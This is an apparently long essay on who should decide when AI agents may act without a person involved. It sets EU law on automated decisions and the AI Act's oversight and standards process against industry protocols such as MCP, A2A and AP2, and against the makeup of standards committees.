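Without waiting for every definition, a legislature could state where a person must stay involved and leave engineers to work out how a company meets that requirement. Supporters of this division see letting an AI system act alone as a political decision because it determines who bears the risk of the system's mistakes. A bank's customers, for example, bear much of the risk that its AI agent will misdirect payments. Few of them will ever join a standards working group, but they can vote for a parliament and challenge its laws in court.

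Law also comes first in Agarwal and Nene's five-layer scheme, but they think it is not enough on its own. A statute such as the European Union's AI Act may require an assessment without specifying methods or benchmarks, which can make evaluations inconsistent. Public authorities that approve vehicles already share the work with engineers in a similar way.

### Where European law already requires a person

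Lawmakers took up this question long before anyone sold AI agents. A French statute of 1978 barred public authorities and private companies from judging someone's behaviour solely from an automated profile, and a European directive of 1995 brought a similar rule to the whole EU. Its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

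A company may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The law therefore involves a human either before the decision takes effect or afterwards, when somebody complains.

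An organisation cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on everything. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, oversight counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the *SCHUFA* case of 2023. It held that a German credit agency itself takes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender then "draws strongly". A statistician could have measured how often lenders departed from the score, but the court still had to decide how much reliance was too much.

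Article 22 applies to agents only when they make decisions about individuals. A landlord's AI agent that rejects a tenant would need one of the exceptions, but an agent that wipes a company's product database would not, however serious the damage. Legislators can also change the rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package to simplify data rules, and the Council of the EU had agreed its position on the package by November 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Anyone who dislikes the result will at least be able to find out which governments and parties supported it.

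The AI Act of 2024 regulates the design of AI systems as well as their use. Under Article 14, a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) states that the provider should identify "appropriate human oversight measures" before the system goes on the market.

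A company could let a high-risk system make thousands of decisions in a row without a person approving each one and still comply, provided that someone could follow what the system was doing and step in effectively.

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate, an exception that covers many of the uses that worry people most. The requirement is still the clearest case in the Act of a legislature refusing to let a system act alone, because it specifies the action,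 the number of people, their qualifications and when they must step in.

Most agents fall outside Article 14. It covers only high-risk systems, and a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. The listed purposes include recruitment, credit assessment, education and critical infrastructure, and the Act also covers AI in the safety components of products such as lifts. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on classification treat linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, so a company cannot avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment tool into several parts. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either. But an agent that orders office supplies or writes software for an online shop is not high-risk, even if it runs unattended for a week.

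### From a legal duty to a European standard

The EU relies on harmonised standards for details that Article 14 omits, such as how quickly a stop function must work or how to make sure that two reviewers judge a match independently. It has worked this way since 1985, when it began to confine product laws to "essential requirements", as the European Commission explained in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman.

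The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request. It sent the first one for AI in 2023 and replaced it in 2025, after the AI Act became law. Both went to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose members are national bodies, as in ISO and IEC. Their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, which has existed since June 2021, drafts the standards. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they do not vote or write any of the text. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment, and normally to a formal vote.

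The Commission reviews the finished standard against the law and the request. Its checklist says the wording must be clear and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and different assessors must be able to reproduce the tests. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If not, the Commission can refuse to publish the reference, but it says it has no power to interfere in the technical content. After publication, a member state or the European Parliament can still object formally, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

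Once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to a harmonised standard, Article 40 of the AI Act gives providers who follow the standard a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Providers may comply in another way, but they must then show that they meet the requirements. Under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system may assess the system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. Providers of most other high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses assess their own systems whether or not they apply the standards.

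As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, provided no suitable standard is in place or likely to appear soon. These specifications carry the same presumption, but a provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, although it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

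Under this arrangement, a public authority makes the first and last decisions. In between, it relies heavily on the drafters, because the Commission can only accept or reject what they produce, or start again under Article 41, which it is clearly reluctant to do.

### What the human oversight draft covers

Arthur Cox reported in December 2026 that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the standard's publication to August. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, so it covers how a company organises its work rather than when a person must step in. The Commission had considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose but rejected it because it uses a different concept of risk and its management system has a different aim. The rejection was a setback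 for Cihon's hope that governments would build on SC 42's work.

Other drafts are further behind. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for enquiry in May 2026. Human oversight originally shared a draft with logging and transparency, and the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still cited that shared draft. Human oversight is now a separate part, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body published the draft of that part in August 2026, and the German enquiry ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

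The table of contents that DIN published follows Article 14 closely:

| What Article 14 requires | Matching headings in the draft |
|---|---|
| Oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and setting | Risk scenarios; reaction timeframe; selection and documentation of measures |
| Awareness of the tendency to over-trust | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
| Correct interpretation of output | Output interpretation support; training material |
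| Power to disregard, override or reverse output | Disregard; override; reverse |
| A safe stop | Safe state transition |
| Two-person check for biometric matches | Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs; reviewer independence; reviewer competency |

The last row is the best example of what supporters of this view want. Legislators decided that two people must confirm a match, and engineers are working out how to stop the software from releasing an unreviewed one.

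For all other systems, the draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. None of these headings refers to approval before the system acts. For example, a company that reviews an agent's decisions every Friday lets the agent act alone for the rest of the week. A legislature was meant to decide whether a particular high-risk agent may work this way, but Article 14 leaves that decision to the provider's assessment of risk, with the standard as a guide.

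None of the draft's headings mentions agents. According to DIN, the draft applies to AI systems in any sector, so a high-risk agent would have to meet the same requirements as a scoring tool. The heading "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" is especially relevant to agents, because an agent that takes 50 actions a minute may leave its supervisor no time to read them, let alone stop one. A lenient clause under that heading could excuse providers from closely supervising the fastest systems, while a strict one could force them to slow an agent down.

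The choice of test can also affect how demanding the law is. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects tests to range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a given setting. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the supervisor has heard about the tendency to over-trust AI. An experimenter might insert wrong answers and count how many the supervisor catches. A company could pass the first test and fail the second with the same staff and software, although Article 14 requires "effective" oversight in both cases.

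The Commission's checklist discourages drafters from interpreting legal requirements, but writing a test of effective oversight seems to require interpreting "effective". The checklist also favours requirements on a product's design over requirements on a company's competence or resources. This approach suits a stop button better than it suits the problem of a supervisor who is tired or has too many screens to watch. Article 26 of the Act partly addresses this problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

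Supporters of legislation can answer that the law should be more exact. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches shows that a legislature can write specific requirements. The law could also require a person's approval before an agent moves more than a certain sum or changes a prescription, and leave only the mechanism to JTC 21. So far, the EU has not set such a rule for any general class of actions by agents.

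### Late standards and a later law

The Commission's first request set a deadline of April 2025, more than a year before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply, but JTC 21 missed it. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. It later pressed CEN and CENELEC to deliver the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

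CEN and CENELEC (2025) responded in October with a shortcut they called exceptional and temporary. If the enquiry on a draft goes well, they can skip the formal vote and publish, leaving the comments from the enquiry for the next version. This saves time, but if a hospital spots a weakness in the override clause, the standard might still be published unchanged. If the Commission then cites it, providers that follow it would have a presumption of conformity while JTC 21 prepares a replacement.

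The EU also postponed the law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July. The duties for high-risk systems had been due to start applying in August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, credit assessment, biometrics and critical infrastructure
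- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts

The recitals attribute the delay to late standards and to slow progress in setting up national authorities. This is a serious problem for the view that law decides and standards only supply the method. Parliament and the governments set the duty and its date in 2024. A committee with no authority over either then fell behind, and Article 14 will start to bind providers of the listed systems 16 months later than planned.

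The delay may matter for longer than that. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and stay outside Article 14 as long as it did not change the design significantly. Developers tend to update AI agents often, so many would probably lose this exemption fairly soon, but there will be disputes over which updates are significant.

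Legislators did take back some control. The Commission's November 2025 proposal linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, and set latest start dates in case these never arrived. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so a further delay in JTC 21 will not by itself postpone the duties again. Parliament and the governments could still vote for another postponement, but they would have to do it openly.

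Regulators can help providers in the meantime. The Commission has said that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps, and AESIA wrote its oversight guideline for this interim period, promising to update it as the standards develop. Guidance from a regulator carries no presumption of conformity, but it shows that a public authority can explain a legal duty before a standards body has finished, which weakens the argument that the duties had to wait.

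### The status of a cited standard

A private committee's text can acquire legal force when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose after a youth centre in Dublin cracked because the crushed rock beneath it contained pyrite, a mineral that can make rock swell. The builder sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about a harmonised standard on such materials. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It stressed that the Commission starts, manages and monitors the drafting process. It also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court on how to establish whether the rock met the terms of the contract.

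The ruling means that judges could settle the meaning of an unclear override clause in a future standard on human oversight. IEEE SA, by contrast, leaves its users to argue over ambiguous clauses until somebody revises them. The ruling also makes it harder for the Commission to disclaim responsibility for a standard. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts, but maintained that the technical content belongs to the standards bodies.

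If a standard is part of the law, people should presumably be able to read it without paying. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, arguing that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which hold copyright in their standards and earn money by selling them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure, based on the rule of law and free access to the law.

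The Commission reads this judgment narrowly. It argues that a standard has no legal effect before its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the right of access does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. This reading is plausible, because the Court relied on the legal effects of standards already in force. But under it, the public gains a right to the text only after the best chance to change it has passed. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, but people who comment on the override clause still have no right to read the minutes to learn why the drafters chose it.

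The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that objects to who writes the standards as well as to the secrecy. In November 2026 Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request still leaves the law to decide and standards to supply the method. Supporters of that division have reason to welcome the request, since their case depends on people being able to see whether the drafters are supplying a method or changing the rule.

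### State laws and private assessors

Some American state legislators have proposed pairing law with private assessors rather than with officially requested standards. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state would license private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers. Each organisation would propose its own plan for auditing developers and reducing risks. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

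The original SB 813 resembles the European presumption of conformity, because under both, following a privately written text improves a company's legal position. They differ in what the legislature decides first. In Europe, Article 14 at least requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and stop it. Under SB 813, the private organisation would have set many of the requirements as well as checking compliance, so an organisation content with unsupervised payments could have certified a developer whose agents made them. Competition could have made this worse by giving developers an incentive to choose the most lenient certifier, although the state could have revoked a certifier's licence.

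California's AB 1405 addressed the narrower problem of whether assessors can be trusted. In its 2025 form, it would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct, roughly as accreditation oversees certifiers. This would help under any division of labour, including the European one, but even an honest auditor needs a rule to check against. Illinois SB 315 (2026) is a related measure that combines statutory duties for AI developers with outside assessment.

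## The case that formal bodies are too slow and working protocols will set the rules

Developers already connect agents to email accounts, databases and payment cards, so their software has to handle permissions even if auditors have no rule to check it against. Some people in the industry therefore expect the rules for agents to come from the protocols developers adopt, with formal standards bodies later refining and approving what is already in use.

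The internet offers good precedents. Netscape released SSL, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser, in 1995, and the IETF published a successor, TLS, in 1999. The FIDO Alliance, an industry consortium, wrote specifications for signing in without a password, and the ITU adopted two of them as Recommendations in 2018. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that shopping by agents needs a shared standard just as online shopping needed the padlock. He wants the standard to prove which agent is acting and who deployed it, to limit what the agent may do, and to let a person trace and withdraw the agent's authority.

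### How protocols carry permission

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI models to outside tools. A company with a calendar service, for example, can run an MCP server that offers a tool for creating events. The application that runs the agent requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The language model picks one, the application sends the call, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and use them without a person choosing each one.

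Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) covers access to the server. It uses OAuth, a common method for giving an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. When an agent first tries to read a user's files, for example, the server refuses and names the permission required, "files:read". The application then opens a browser window where the user consents, and an authorisation server issues a token, a piece of data that the application attaches to every later request as proof of permission. If the agent then tries to change a file, the server refuses again and names "files:write", and the application can request a broader token.

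An OAuth token can cover a whole class of actions. A user who grants an agent "files:write" on Monday may find by Friday that it has rewritten 300 files, all within its permission. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects refresh tokens, which let an application renew its access, to become particularly important because agents may keep working long after the user's first involvement. The token can therefore amount to permission to take those actions alone, even if the user thought of it as signing in.

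MCP also has a supervision clause, under which a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call and applications "SHOULD" ask the user to confirm operations. In internet specifications, a capitalised "should", unlike "must", allows a developer to do otherwise for a good reason. MCP mandates no particular way for users to interact with tools, so a developer can build an agent that never asks for confirmation and still comply.

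Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, is a protocol that lets agents pass work to one another. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, describes four objects in A2A. An agent card contains an agent's identity, what it can do and how to authenticate with it. A task is the unit of work, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is the task's output. An agent can send a task, check on it or cancel it, and the receiving agent can reject it.

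The receiving agent can also stop halfway and ask for authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to restart a payments service but instead returns the task with the status "authorisation required". This is useful, but the request goes to whoever sent the task. Under A2A the sender can be an application or another agent, in which case a person sees the request only if the sender passes it on.

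The Agent Name Service (ANS) deals with identity. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS on top of the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses such as example.com. Under *ANS v2* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, a registration authority first sets the applicant a challenge that only the domain's controller can answer. If the applicant passes, the authority attests to the agent's identity, and a public log records events such as registration.

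If an agent claims to come from a bank, ANS could confirm that it is linked to the bank's domain. The Linux Foundation also wants others to be able to check whom an agent represents and what permissions it has. Someone at the bank would still have to grant those permissions. Open Source Watch, a newsletter, called ANS "more of a roadmap than reality" and noted that it would take some control away from AI platforms with their own agent directories.

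Other groups are drafting smaller pieces. FIDO has one group working on how users authenticate and delegate authority to agents, and another on payments that agents initiate. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two groups at the IETF. One is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but it leaves enforcement out, so a publisher's preference is only a request. The other is developing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites. A W3C community group has been drafting WebMCP, which would let a web page offer its functions to an agent as tools. Flanagan found less duplication among these efforts than one might expect.

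### A purchase with nobody watching

Payments are the clearest test of how much a protocol can settle, because an agent that buys something needs permission that strangers will accept. Google, which created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), points out that today's payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy". AP2 works as an extension of A2A and has a mode for purchases made while the user is absent.

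AP2 records permission in signed documents called mandates. An open mandate sets limits before anyone knows exactly what the agent will buy, and a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. Suppose a user wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $300 in total. The purchase would run roughly as follows:

1. The user approves and signs two open mandates. One lists acceptable sellers and items, and the other sets the $300 budget and the card the agent may use. The user then leaves.
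2. When sales open, the agent contacts a seller and fills a cart with two tickets at $140 each and a $15 fee, for a total of $295.
3. The seller signs a description of this order and asks for a mandate.
4. The agent finds the open mandates whose limits fit the order and creates closed mandates for exactly these tickets at $295.
5. The agent sends the closed payment mandate to the credential provider, a company that holds the user's payment details, and to the card network if one is involved. If the mandate passes their checks, the agent receives a payment credential.
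6. The agent gives the seller this credential and the closed checkout mandate. The seller confirms that the order matches the one it signed and asks its payment processor to take the money.
7. The processor accepts or rejects the payment, and a signed receipt goes back to the agent and the credential provider.

The order of the last few messages comes from Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. Under AP2, the companies that check mandates receive closed mandates whether or not the user was present.

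If the seller's fee were $30, the order would come to $310, more than the budget mandate allows, and the agent would need either a cheaper order or a new mandate. The seller also has a reason to insist on the documents. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, an extension to a related protocol for online shops, forbids a business to complete a checkout without the mandate if both the business and the shopping platform support the extension. Afterwards, the signed receipts and mandates give both sides evidence in a dispute, and they are a better record than most people have of what they told a human assistant to buy.

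AP2 can therefore carry a permission from the user to the seller and help stop a purchase that exceeds it. But the user chose the $300 limit, and AP2 would carry a $30,000 limit in the same way. It also doesn't specify how the agent selects a mandate when the user has signed several. Under the "Trusted Agent Provider" model in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the company that provides the agent may sign the open mandates with its own key instead of the user's. The seller then relies on that company's word that the user agreed, although the company may well benefit from the sale.

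### Seven years against 21 months

Formal standards on autonomous systems have taken much longer than the protocols:

| Document | Start | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001, transparency | Authorised December 2016 | Approved December 2021 |
| IEEE 7009, fail-safe design | Authorised June 2017 | Approved May 2024 |
| IEEE P2817, guide to verifying autonomous systems | About 2020 | Unfinished in June 2026 |
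| MCP | First version November 2024 | Fifth release July 2026 |

The original authorisation for IEEE's fail-safe standard, *P7009* (2017), was due to expire at the end of 2021, and the project overran that date by more than two years. *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) described P2817 as "approaching completion" after six years. IEEE SA's committee backed an extension to the end of 2026, even though P2817 is only a guide. The new projects on knowledge management agents and factory robots would have until December 2029.

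MCP went through five releases in under 21 months. The latest was its largest revision since launch, and its maintainers published a release candidate with a fixed date for the final version. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP, four times as many as at the start of the year, and calls MCP the industry standard. Anthropic created MCP, so it has an interest in that description, and automated systems can inflate the count by downloading the same kit many times. Still, no formal standard on agents is used nearly as widely. A2A was also adopted quickly. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports support from major cloud platforms within a year.

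Agents also change while a committee is drafting. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, against about seven months for the whole period since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a little over four months, using a stricter success rate of 80%. At one doubling every four months, a standard four-year IEEE project would span:

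48 months ÷ 4 months per doubling = 12 doublings

Twelve doublings multiply the starting length by 2¹², or 4,096, so a one-hour task would become a 4,096-hour task, about two years of full-time work. This is arithmetic, not a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. A doubling time of seven months would give about seven doublings and a factor of roughly 116, while one of 89 days would give about 16 doublings and a factor of more than 80,000. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, so nobody could currently confirm most of this growth even if it happened.

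Delay does the most damage to a standard that sets a performance threshold. A committee that decided in 2026 which tasks were too long for an unsupervised agent might publish its standard in 2030, when the test tasks would probably be far too easy. P3777, IEEE's project on benchmarks for agents, has this problem. The harmonised standards for the European AI Act were so late that legislators postponed the duties those standards were meant to support.

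### Where the years go

The voting rules account for little of the delay. The ballots and comment periods for a full ISO standard total 38 weeks by default. The fail-safe standard's working group began its ballot about 77 months after authorisation, and approval came roughly six months later. More than nine-tenths of the time passed before anyone outside the working group could vote.

A committee that starts from a finished text could therefore save years. IEEE SA's committee recommended two projects solely to adopt specifications from another organisation, including one on connected autonomous vehicles. IEEE could in principle do the same with MCP or AP2. That would follow the sequence that believers in working protocols predict, and the formal body would add a wider vote and a stable edition that contracts could cite.

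Lighter documents, such as the Technical Specification that SC 42 published on controllability, can also save time. ISO issues International Workshop Agreements, which a workshop of interested parties writes without going through a technical committee, sometimes in less than a year. CEN and CENELEC have a European equivalent. These agreements rest on a narrower consensus, and ISO's last for six years at most. A European workshop agreement cannot serve as a harmonised standard, so a company that followed one would not be presumed to comply with the AI Act.

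Rapid changes to a protocol can also cause problems for the people who use it. MCP's July release replaced the way servers keep track of a connection and discouraged one method of registering applications that earlier versions had supported. At the same time, its maintainers introduced a formal deprecation policy so that future changes would not break what developers had built. If a hospital wrote a particular version of MCP into a five-year contract, the clause could be out of date within months.

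Some clauses also don't need to change as models improve. A rule that an agent must carry proof of whose authority it has, stop when a person withdraws that authority and keep a record of its actions could apply to a model from 2024 or 2030. For example, the Model Context Protocol (2024) has a sentence about a person being able to deny tool calls, and the July 2026 release repeats it unchanged, although the models using the protocol had improved enormously in between. Tabata also notes that the recent changes to authorisation in MCP introduce no fundamentally new concepts, since companies have used the underlying methods for years. The doubling times are therefore a strong reason not to have a slow committee choose test scores, but a weak reason to keep it from writing rules on authority, stopping and records.

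### Who sets the defaults

A protocol can check a token in milliseconds, but a person or an organisation has to decide what the token should allow. The authorisation server issues tokens, and its workings are outside MCP's scope. Explaining the roles in OAuth, the Agentic AI Foundation compares the authorisation server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer. A passport office follows a policy on who may have a passport. For agents, the equivalent policy usually comes from the company that runs the service or from a user who wants to get on with the task.

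In practice, the developers of protocols and applications influence many of these decisions through defaults. Authorisation is "OPTIONAL" in MCP, as it was in the Model Context Protocol (2025). Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet in May 2026 and that 40.55% of them offered tools without authentication. The figure suggests that many developers will leave out a protection that a protocol makes optional. It does not measure how many servers were dangerous, since one that only reports the weather may not need authentication. This fits Cihon's distinction between network and enforced standards, because tools will not connect without MCP's message format but will work without the confirmation prompt.

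Most of the organisations that could change "should" to "must" are consortia of companies with products to sell. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI contributed the founding projects of the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). According to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*, Gold members pay $200,000 and Silver members $10,000, while approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join as associates for free. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new paying members and named David Nalley, who works for Amazon Web Services, as chair of its governing board.

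FIDO's work on agents has similar leadership. People from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its authentication group, and people from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, according to the FIDO Alliance. Google contributed AP2 as a starting text, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework for recording what the user authorised. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, observes that the donation also keeps Google deeply involved in the field. FIDO plans to evaluate and develop both texts further, so Google and Mastercard may not get everything they want. But whoever supplies the first draft generally has an advantage over people who have to propose amendments.

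These companies know a lot about fraud and software security, and they have good reason to prevent unauthorised purchases, which lose them money and customers. They have less reason to ask whether an authorised agent should be buying at all, because they earn more when agents buy more. A person whose job application is rejected by an automated screening agent, or whose data an agent copies, is not a party to the transaction and has no key to sign with.

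Shikiar's own history of payments shows how long an industry can tolerate a known weakness. American cards relied on magnetic stripes, which did not secure individual transactions, and he puts US losses from card fraud at more than $16 billion by 2014. The industry forced a move to chips only then, years after other countries. He also cites Europe's Strong Customer Authentication, which requires extra proof of identity for many electronic payments, as an example of successful cooperation, but European companies adopted it because a law required them to.

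## The case that standards bodies should not decide this question

Companies that sell AI agents also send experts to the committees of ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC, so they keep their influence when a question moves from an industry protocol to a formal standards body. Critics make three objections: acceptable risk is a political matter, the committees do not represent the people who bear the risk, and nobody should license some kinds of autonomy. Balancing the committees' membership better would address only the second objection.

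### Acceptable risk as a political choice

Suppose a bank's agent makes a million payments a month and sends one in 50,000 to the wrong account, or 20 a month. Clerks who check unusual payments would catch 15 of the 20 and cost the bank $30,000 a month. If the average misdirected payment is $4,000, the clerks prevent losses of:

15 × $4,000 = $60,000

Keeping the clerks leaves a bank $30,000 a month better off if it has to refund its customers, and $30,000 a month worse off if it can leave the losses with them. The agent's error rate is the same in both cases, so further testing of the agent would not show which choice is right.

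Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies, which had little experience with fundamental rights. The final Act still leaves much undecided. Article 9, for instance, requires the risk that remains after a provider's precautions to be "acceptable" but doesn't set a level. When the European Ombudsman opened her inquiry in 2025, she noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

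*Standardised bias?*, an article on European standards bodies and the AI Act, recounts the argument that this leaves a standards body with a dilemma. It can settle such questions itself, though it arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so, or it can look for a consensus that may not exist among people whose interests conflict. The article is about bias, but much the same dilemma applies to the bank and its customers.

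The best evidence for this objection is the dispute over the word "risk" that contributed to the European Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that ISO means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO's concept, the customers' $60,000 would count mainly insofar as it cost the bank refunds, fines or lost business.

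An anonymous expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against their own profit. The expert said nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to fit it to a law. SC 42 had apparently treated a choice about whose losses count as a matter of terminology. The interview appears in the group's *Bias baked in* (2025), which is openly hostile to industry's role, but the Commission independently confirmed the difference in meaning.

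Taken too far, though, this objection would stop standards bodies from setting any safety standard. Every safety standard contains a judgment about acceptable risk, including those on how easily a toy may catch fire, and few people want a parliament to vote on flame tests. Legislatures also delegate important decisions in other fields to experts. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper critical of the standards bodies, accepts that delegation is not in itself a problem and cites central banking as a precedent.

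A central bank, however, has a mandate from a legislature, and its governor has to explain her decisions in public. Toy makers and parents agree that burning a child is a harm, so a toy safety committee mostly has to work out how to prevent burns. There is less agreement about what the people affected by an AI system are owed. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two academics whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites, point out that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as proof of compliance with fundamental rights.

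Standards also tend to prescribe a process rather than a result. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, conceded that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. A bank could follow every prescribed step for assessing its payment agent and still cause 20 customers a month to lose money.

The objection is therefore convincing where a law leaves the threshold open, as Article 9 does, but much weaker where a committee only specifies how to count misdirected payments.

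### Who sits on the committees

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that international standards produce winners and losers even when everyone involved describes the work as technical. They also argued that companies do better when their national standards body gets them information early and coordinates their position. If that is right, who sits on the committees matters a good deal.

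CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others clearly described as members, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. It also counted the members of national AI committees in the few countries that publish membership lists. These committees decide how their countries' delegations vote in JTC 21.

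| Committee | Companies | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people found) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands (52 members) | 30 people | Not reported | Fewer organisations than there were branches of Philips |

Critics usually quote the JTC 21 figure, but it is the weakest of the four. It relies on what people said about themselves or one another online, and the Observatory could not confirm every membership. The Commission told the Observatory that more than 200 experts had registered. If the total was 200 and included all 143, the share from companies and consultancies was between 39% and 68%, depending on how many of the other 57 also came from either group. The Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in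 who reports their membership, but consultants have an incentive to advertise theirs.

The European Commission later gave the Ombudsman a very different result, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent the experts in March 2025. It said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of them. A year earlier, it had acknowledged that industry was still the majority. The membership may have changed, or the people who answered may not have been typical. The categories could also explain some of the difference. If consultants called themselves independents, the two counts might describe much the same committee, because without the 24 consultants, the Observatory's corporate share falls to 54 of 143 people, or 38%.

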